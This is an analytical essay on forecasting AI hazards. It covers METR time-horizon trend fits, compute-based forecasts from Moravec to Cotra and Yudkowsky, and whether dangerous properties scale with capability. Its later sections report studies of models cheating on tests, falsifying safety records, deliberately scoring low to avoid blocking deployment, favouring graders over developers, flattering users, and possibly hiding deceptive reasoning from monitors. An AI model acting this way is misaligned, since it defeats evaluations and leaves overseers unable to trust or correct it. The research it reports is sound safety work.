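Here h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. In the best fit, the inflection point, where growth begins to slow on a linear scale, falls on 6 June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at that point. The longest horizons were then around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

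The curve fitted well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, so missing a recent model's horizon by 50 minutes adds 2,500 to the total, while a tenfold error on a model with a five-second horizon adds less than 1. The curve's shape therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a tenfold error the same weight at any date. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair.

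The S-curve forecast failed almost immediately. The preprint's data did not include Opus 4.5, but METR had already estimated that model's time horizon at 320 minutes. Opus 4.6, released the same month as the preprint, reached about 720 minutes. Some of the gap reflects METR's new tasks, but raising the curve's ceiling by 55 percent, as much as GPT-5's score rose, would bring it to only about 310 minutes. Alexander cites this forecast among limits announced too early.

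Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which deserves a separate verdict. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's base ability and one for reasoning:

h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

where r counts only for reasoning models. They found that b had its inflection point in November 2024 and expected r to follow in June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off afterwards, so Opus 4.6 could not refute it.

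The idea resembles Burg and Ausubel's waves of chip density, but with the waves multiplied instead of added. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and then more slowly as each curve reaches its inflection point. If k components are all in their early phase, the product grows like e^(kx). When one levels off, the rate falls from k to about k − 1. Growth can speed up only if a new component joins, as reasoning did in 2024. Ge and colleagues assume that no further component will arrive, and they acknowledge that another breakthrough would change the result.

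Evidence from after July 2026 also counts against a plateau, though less directly. *Trends in AI*, updated in November, still shows a linear rise of 14 ECI points a year. METR's update that month found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Neither source repeats the measurement Ge and colleagues used.

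Their more modest claim, that past data alone cannot rule out a plateau, is still true for the reason Goodman gave. *Position*, a version for the ICML machine-learning conference, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", although according to its abstract the aim is still not to establish a rigorous forecast.

### Disputes about the time horizon

Some critics think METR's measurements are too thin to support a trend. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people draw large conclusions from about 14 tasks. It also notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four. METR's smooth curve cannot follow such a sudden drop, so it put the horizon at 59 minutes. METR's larger suite partly answers the criticism. It has twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the uncertainty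 range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined whether the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty for an AI. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Longer tasks were harder for AI overall, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length made almost no difference. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

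The leading models of 2024 were passing through that easy stretch, which could have made their progress look faster than it was. Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that this is not the main explanation. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into time, the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that for longer tasks, difficulty may again rise more slowly or more steeply with human time than the straight line implies.

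The choice of threshold also changes the trend. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. On this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. Over two years, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 6,300 and 12, respectively. The faster trend cannot be measured for long, because the horizon has no finite value once a model is more reliable than people at every task length.

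Newer models' tendency to cheat on tests has begun to interfere with measurement of the trend. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on which attempts METR recognises as cheating and how it scores them.

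Naam objects that the tasks are too tidy. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he calculates that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from ECI scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the particular project may be up to ten times as fast. The 80 percent threshold also contributes. OpenAI's agents already complete almost half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, so a 50 percent horizon on such tasks would be hours long.

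A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and the trend would still be useful. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If the gap continues to widen, the error in a forecast based on METR's trend will keep growing. But five months of data from one company, which Naam adjusted himself for faulty tools and unclear instructions, are not enough to establish a widening gap.

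METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), responds to some of these complaints with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that a METR researcher maintains that the original findings withstand the criticism of the method.

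The weak results on judgement fit how developers now train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Such tasks are also the easiest to put in a test suite. The faster growth since 2024 may therefore hold mainly for these tasks. A forecaster who applies that growth rate to a hazard has to ask how much of the dangerous task a program could check.

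## From a compute trend to a date

A forecaster who knew exactly how fast compute would grow, and how much each increase would improve AI systems, still could not name a date without the third step, finding the level at which the rising quantity starts to matter. Since the 1980s, several forecasters have tried to get that level from the human brain by estimating how much computation a brain does, then working out when computers will match it. They usually predict when human-level AI will arrive rather than when a particular harm will occur, but any danger that depends on such systems is just as hard to date.

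### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina, the part of the brain whose calculations researchers understood best, and used it to estimate that the whole brain does about 10^13 operations a second. He then extended the trend in computing power and projected that a supercomputer would reach that speed by about 2010.

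The method is attractive because even a bad estimate of the brain's computing power seems to change the forecast date relatively little. If available computing power doubles every 18 months, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the forecast date only about five years too early, and one that is a thousand times too low makes it about 15 years too early.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky dates the machine capable of 10^13 operations per second to 2008. The largest supercomputers, including Japan's Earth Simulator in 2002, had passed that speed some years earlier, but they cost far more than the $10 million Moravec had in mind.

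It is less clear what else Moravec predicted. Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue with invented lines, in which Moravec forecasts human-level AI for around 2010. Readers objected that in his book Moravec predicted only that the necessary computing power would be available for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030. One of them pointed to the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028, but another who checked the book thought this also referred to hardware. Moravec did expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years. The lack of human-level AI in 2010 therefore doesn't refute him, though it shows that a fast enough computer was not sufficient to produce it.

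Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 1999. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029, according to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025). In 2001 he named 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy roughly that much computing power. Carl Shulman said in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that the end of Dennard scaling and the slower fall in the price of computation had surprised both Moravec and Kurzweil.

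### Cotra's anchors

Moravec compared the brain with a computer running a finished program, but training a modern AI model takes far more computation than running it. Training GPT-3 on the kind of machine that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Epoch AI describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck, so that forecasters can estimate a measurable quantity instead of directly tackling the harder question of when such AI will arrive.

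Alexander explains the calculation in *Biological Anchors*. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, each of which fires about once a second, and each firing counts as roughly one operation, so the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. Cotra compared other human designs with their natural counterparts and allowed an AI system ten times as much compute as the brain. Assuming about ten operations a second for each parameter, the system would have 10^15 parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3.

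The compute needed to train a system to do human-level work depends on what Cotra calls the horizon, meaning how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. (METR's time horizon is different and measures finished models.) Nobody knew which horizon such work requires, so she considered minutes, hours and years. She added three estimates from biology and weighted all six by how plausible she found them.

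| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| The human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The childhood figure is the brain's 10^15 FLOP a second multiplied by about 10^9 seconds. Cotra's median for this anchor was higher, about 10^28 FLOP. The genome anchor treats the genome's information as the parameters of a model that learns over a long horizon. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and by 10^5 operations a second per animal, counting every animal as a nematode worm because the others hardly affect the total. The remaining 10 percent of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

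The next step is to estimate when somebody could afford the training. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10^16, about twenty times the world's total wealth. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 percent of a country's GDP.

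If better algorithms also halve the cost every 2.5 years, it halves four times by 2025, to about $6 × 10^14. That is about 600,000 times the budget, or 19 doublings. After that, the three rates together close the gap by 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so the training becomes affordable about 15 years later, in 2040. If the requirement is a thousand times larger or smaller, the date moves about eight years later or earlier.

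Doing this for all the anchors, each with its own wide range, gave Cotra a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. As Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe it, the model estimates only when the necessary compute will be attainable, and someone would still have to build the system.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky's objection is that the date depends on three things, and a forecaster can graph only one of them. The first is the computing power available over time, C(t). The second is knowledge of how to build AI, K(t), which has no agreed unit. The third is R(K), the computing power that AI requires at each level of knowledge, about which almost nothing is known. The event happens at the time T when

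C(T) = R(K(T))

Since C keeps rising and R falls as people learn more, the two will eventually meet, but a precise graph of C does not show when.

He illustrates this with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law were exactly true and the minimum were now 10 points above the IQ of the cleverest person who would do it, the world would have 15 years left. If the minimum were 60 points above, the world would have 90 years. Nobody knows the current minimum, so knowing the exact rate of decline wouldn't be enough to predict a date. People who knew the law would still know that the danger was growing and that they needed to act.

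Cotra answers this problem by using the brain to get a rough value for R. Yudkowsky replies that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one is no guide to the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In a similar example from Alexander, a Victorian who knew that the Moon travels through space might have predicted spaceships for the year when ships grew as large as the Moon. With a little fudging, extrapolating from the growth in ship size up to the *Great Eastern* gives 2052, which is also Cotra's median.

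The quantity that matters can also change with the technique. When Moravec wrote, a chess program searched through possible moves and had no large training phase. As late as 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because researchers had no standard way to improve a single model by using more computation. Moravec could not have known that training compute would become the main cost. Yudkowsky expected some later change to make Cotra's figures irrelevant too.

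Cotra's model allows for better algorithms, but only as a steady fall in the compute required. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. At her rate, AI had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the techniques of 2006 should have matched any later system if given 50 times the compute. He thought this was plainly false, because the older methods could not make use of that much compute. Later work found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, which is consistent with his argument.

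Yudkowsky also believed that Cotra's dates were too late, since researchers would look for methods that needed less compute than the one she had considered. In the dialogue, his opponents ask how an estimate can be worthless and still predictably wrong in one direction. Yudkowsky concedes that they have a point. He replies that the brain is little help in estimating the date, but that he expects AI before 2052 for other reasons. The second claim is much harder to defend, because a new technique might need more compute than the old one, as deep learning did.

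Yudkowsky also argues, following the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts of AI always place it about 30 years ahead. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead. This is a reason for suspicion, but a correct forecast made 30 years before the event would look the same.

### What compute can still rule out

Shulman replied that compute is informative even when the exact requirement is unknown. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. He thought forecasters should give most of their attention to the input that changed most, particularly since much new software exists to exploit new hardware.

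He thought that compute could narrow the range of plausible dates. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so AI is unlikely to need far more compute than evolution used in total. Systems with less computing power than an insect's brain are also unlikely to match human intelligence. If investment is carrying AI quickly across the orders of magnitude in between, a forecaster should put more probability on the years when that is happening and less on later ones, when growth in compute may have slowed. Another participant replied that compute might be the best evidence available and still not be good evidence.

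In Christiano's chess comparison, whether hardware or algorithms mattered more depends on the level of play. Hardware mattered more for winning the 1995 championship. Better algorithms produced a 50-fold saving over about 20 years, halving the cost every 3.5 years, while hardware halved it at least every two. Christiano left out engines that use neural networks so that the computation spent on training them would not confuse the result. Algorithms mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play, which nobody had reached in 1995. Human-level AI resembles this second case because it is also a standard that nobody had reached.

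One participant suggested a formula, fitted by eye, for why the balance changes. Suppose playing strength is ln(ln C) + t, where C is compute and t is time, and compute grows as e^t. Strength is then ln t + t, which rises at a rate of

1/t + 1

The first term comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware contributes more until t = 1, and software contributes more afterwards. Hardware's share of past progress can therefore be a poor guide to its future share.

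Erdil defends using the human brain as a reference point for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, because those tasks have no trend to extend. He notes that in 2016 a well-known table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. The brain at least shows that human-level intelligence is possible with about 10^15 FLOP a second to run, 10^24 FLOP of lifetime learning, a human's amount of data, and a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found. Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2023 without producing human-level AI, so he concludes that their algorithms are still worse than the brain's.

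Erdil estimates the probability from how much computation the search for a good enough algorithm might take. He assumes this amount is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^30 FLOP, which is perhaps what developers have already used, and 10^45 FLOP, a physical limit on the computation evolution could have used. If developers' total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover 3 of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong, but thinks the real chance is well above that because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

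His answer depends moderately on the endpoints. The 20 percent falls to 16 if developers have spent only 10^26 FLOP so far, and rises to 27 if the upper limit is Cotra's 10^41 instead of 10^45. This supports Shulman's claim that a forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can still say something useful. However, the method gives a probability per decade, which depends mostly on the decision to treat every order of magnitude as equally likely.

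### The forecast six years later

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while her model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold.

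Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the models, algorithmic efficiency grew 30 percent a year, but the later estimate was 200 percent, or a factor of 3. Dividing the models' total annual growth factor of 3.6 by 1.3 leaves about 2.8-fold growth in physical compute. The actual figure for physical compute was 3.6, which matches the models' total only by coincidence.

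The table shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and holds each growth rate constant.

| Requirement in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2022 | 2021 |
| 10^30 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10^35 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^36 | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Alexander puts the whole distance at twelve orders of magnitude, which corresponds to the 10^35 row. Covering it would take 21.6 years at the assumed growth rate of 3.6 times per year (12/log10(3.6)), and 11.7 years at the later estimate of 10.7 times per year (12/log10(10.7)). Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives about 13 years, and correcting only the growth in physical compute gives about 18. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

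Faster growth also means that an error in the threshold shifts the date less. The dates for her three neural-network anchors span about 11 years at the slower rate and 6 at the faster one. Alexander therefore thinks the choice among them mattered less than the growth rate. That is true within this group, but the dates for the full list of anchors still span more than 16 years at the faster rate.

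Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she relied mainly on one paper. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. Later work found that efficiency rises faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made most of the simple gains. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the 16-month estimate she started from accounts for the rest.

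Alexander had missed the problem in his own check in 2022. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, but he also changed the weights and assumed less spending, slower economic growth and a slower fall in prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. Because the changes had opposing effects on the date, the test could not show how much the algorithmic rate mattered by itself. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research was more perceptive. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and criticised her model for using single values for its growth rates instead of ranges.

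The data for the retrospective came from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. According to Alexander, Crox put in the measured growth rates and got human-level AI in 2030. In Crox's own account, the growth rates only bring full automation of the economy forward from about 2040 to late 2034. He gets the rest of the shift by lowering the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, because he estimates that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. He admits that this estimate is hard to ground in data, so the corrected forecast still depends on a guess about the requirement.

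### Which side the record favours

The record so far favours Shulman and Cotra on the inputs. Compute grew roughly as Cotra expected, and AI advanced by using more of it. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have taken it much further, though they added training on human feedback and on reasoning. Yudkowsky also expected that a new technique would eventually make effective compute meaningless, and none has so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts only two clear changes of pace, in training compute around 2010 and in time horizons around 2024, and Alexander considers the second too small to be the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

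The record favours Yudkowsky on the date. The largest error came from the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph properly, and it made the forecast too late, as he had predicted. By 2022, Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040. Her defenders can answer that correcting a single number removes most of the error, which would not be possible if the whole method were worthless. But nobody knew the right number in 2020, and a forecaster using the same method today cannot know which input will turn out to be wrong.

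The third factor, how much compute transformative AI requires, remains untested because there is no agreement that human-level or transformative AI has arrived. Alexander calls 2052 implausible in comparison with newer forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and some of which use the same kind of model as Cotra's. If effective compute keeps growing at the later estimated rate, it will pass Cotra's 10^30 anchor around the end of 2026 and her 10^33 anchor about three years later. If it passes both and transformative AI still does not appear, the requirement is higher than those anchors suggest. Her median of 2052 could still prove about right if she underestimated both the growth rate and the compute required, since the two errors could cancel.

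## Which dangerous properties follow the trend and which follow the technique

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute transformative AI requires would learn only when it could arrive, and not what it would be like. The system might be honest or deceptive, and its workings might be easy or almost impossible to examine. The fourth step of a hazard forecast assumes that the dangerous property comes with capability, whatever the technique. Whether that is true depends on the property, and there are four kinds to consider:

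- Harmful skill is what a system can do when someone directs it, such as breaking into a computer network.
- Tendencies are what it does unprompted, such as deceiving its users or gaming a test.
- Ease of inspection is how well people can find out what it is doing and why.
- Use in the world is what people can accomplish with it, given their own skills, their equipment and the defences against them.

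To separate the trend from the technique, researchers can compare large and small models that a developer built by the same method, so that capability is the main difference. They can also compare versions of one model that were trained differently. Both comparisons are imperfect because extra training usually changes a model's capability as well as its tendencies.

### Skill at cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI systems find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its cyber time horizon is like METR's general one but uses security tasks and an 80 percent success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

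In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 8 and the second by 34. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

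Models' skill at cyberattacks seems to rise with their general skill at software. AISI calculates that METR's time horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, at the same success rate used for cyber tasks. The estimated doubling time for cyber tasks stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

The level of the horizon is much less certain than its direction. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks, and more would probably help. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker with more tokens could do.

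One of those simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. A forecaster who tracked only new releases would have missed this improvement, because it came in an update to an existing model.

### Particular abilities are harder to predict

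General skill can improve steadily while a particular skill appears suddenly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described this contrast in early language models. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a power law as developers add compute:

L = a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants. This equation is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and the measured losses stayed very close to that line over several orders of magnitude.

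Performance on single tasks was much less regular. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare the difference between overall and single-task performance to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. They warn that harmful abilities could appear just as abruptly.

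In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used "emergent" for abilities that appear only in larger models. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the sharp jumps in performance might come from the choice of scoring method, as *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts.

A calculation shows how scoring can have this effect. Suppose an answer has three digits, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer. The score is then p³. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to values of p of about 22, 43 and 93 percent, so the model improves at single digits well before it can get most whole answers right.

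This explanation doesn't cover every case. Ganguli and colleagues also report that the score of DeepMind's Gopher model rose from under 30 percent to 60 percent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25 percent. Each question needs only one answer, so small errors cannot accumulate. The scoring may still hide some progress, because a model gets no credit when the right answer moves from third to second in its ranking.

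A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still be dangerous, because many harms are all-or-nothing too. If each step of a 32-step attack succeeds independently and the attacker cannot retry, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 95 to 98 percent raises the whole attack's chance of success from 3 to 19 to 52 percent. Someone who recorded only complete attacks would have little warning of this rise. AISI also records the average number of steps each model completes, which would show the progress earlier.

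### Safety measures that rise and fall with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked which measures of AI safety track general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into the single weighted score that captured the most variation between models (about 71 percent). They scored every safety test so that a higher result means a safer model. They then correlated the models' ranking on each safety test with their ranking on the capability score, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

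| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Calibration on MMLU | Stated confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
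| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Knowledge useful for weapons rose with capability about as reliably as anything else tested. The results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, at −0.81 and −0.86. The correlation is not inevitable, because developers can try to remove this knowledge from a model. The WMDP test is partly meant to measure how well they succeed.

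More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical but more likely to flatter the user. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, whereas tests of behaviour often do not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each case.

With only 26 models, the weaker correlations are very uncertain. If the models were independent, the 95 percent range would be roughly −0.84 to −0.38 for sycophancy and −0.63 to 0.08 for jailbreaks, so resistance to jailbreaks might not change with capability. But models from the same developer often share data and methods, so the true ranges are wider.

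The models were also all language models from about the same period. The correlation for sycophancy could therefore reflect how developers trained chat models in those years, and a different method could reverse it. The study contains one example of a technique, chat training, changing a property directly. Chat models were worse than base models (the versions before chat training) at matching their confidence to their accuracy, with an average calibration error 11.5 percent higher.

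### How training changes a tendency

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only for the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from one OpenAI reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent.

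This tenfold rise happened within a single training run, so model size cannot explain it. Reinforcement learning can take up a small part of total training compute, so a forecaster who tracked only the total might have missed the rise. But the model also became more capable during the run, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of greater capability.

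A model's awareness that it is being tested affects its behaviour. When Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 against covert rule-breaking, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, while its mentions of being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. Further experiments showed that reasoning about being tested makes covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the test.

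*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) examined the same RL run more closely. "Metagaming" is OpenAI's broader term for reasoning about how the model might be graded or monitored, beyond what the task describes. It increased during the run, even in tests where the total length of the reasoning hardly changed. In one test, where the model could misreport its answers to a safety board, it reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. A forecaster who used reasoning about oversight as a measure of misbehaviour would have predicted an increase that this test did not show.

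The remaining training before o3's release reduced misbehaviour on one test and increased it on another, which no general capability score could have predicted. In the first test, the model could falsify safety records. Metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In the second, the model found out that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as preventing its deployment. Metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring low, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

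Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure a related tendency without relying on what a model writes about its reasons. They took two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred one style of computer code and the developer preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

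grader gap = share of style A when the grader prefers A − share of style A when the grader prefers B

If a model writes style A 80 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow across successive versions from an RL run for o3. It also grew, from 33 to 86 points on one style, when other researchers deliberately trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. This training didn't change the model's parameter count, so the result is good evidence that a tendency can follow the training method. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less after similar training.

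### Whether tendencies grow with size

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. If so, people could forecast it in models not yet built. The researchers studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they found the direction in its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that best separated test prompts from ordinary ones.

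They measured the separation with AUROC, the chance that a random prompt of one kind ranks above a random prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score rose with model size across the four families. They left out a fifth family, Qwen, because its results were anomalous and earlier work had suggested that its training data included benchmark questions. Qwen's scores did not rise with size.

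*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) returned Qwen to the analysis and tested more sizes within each family. Qwen's score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and rose to 0.73 at 32 billion. Gemma 2's score fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions.

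Manek's small, single-author workshop paper undermines the claim that one law holds for every model family. It does not directly contradict the measurements by Chaudhary and colleagues, because it tested an older generation of Gemma than they did. A trend across families can also arise when the largest models happen to come from a developer whose methods produce high scores. Both studies show only that the information is present inside a model, not that the model acts on it.

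Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how the form of AI failures changes with scale. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance. A powerful system's errors would come mostly from bias if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, and mostly from variance if its failures resembled industrial accidents.

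Incoherence increased as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the experiment. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of capable AI to be accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

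That conclusion needs care, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and this share can rise while the error itself falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half from bias and half from variance. If a larger model has an error of 0.20, with 0.08 from bias and 0.12 from variance, its incoherence is 60 percent instead of 50, even though both kinds of error are smaller. Users can also reduce inconsistent errors by combining several answers, but this doesn't remove consistent errors.

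### Readable reasoning

Developers adopted reasoning models because models gave better answers when they wrote out their reasoning. This also gave researchers a text they could search for deception. Apollo Research and OpenAI relied on that text to count mentions of testing and to find out why models broke rules.

The model's written reasoning is already an imperfect record. It can run to many pages without reaching a clear conclusion, and models sometimes use words in unusual ways. During the RL run, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, which OpenAI found only after extensive manual review. OpenAI also cannot yet tell whether metagaming fell in the test with falsified records because the model's reasons changed or because it stopped writing them down.

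Developers could make matters worse by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions deception, because the model may learn to deceive without mentioning it. Apollo Research and OpenAI warned that training practices that reduce transparency could hide misalignment instead of removing it, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. In May 2026 AISI published a report on how oversight of AI might degrade.

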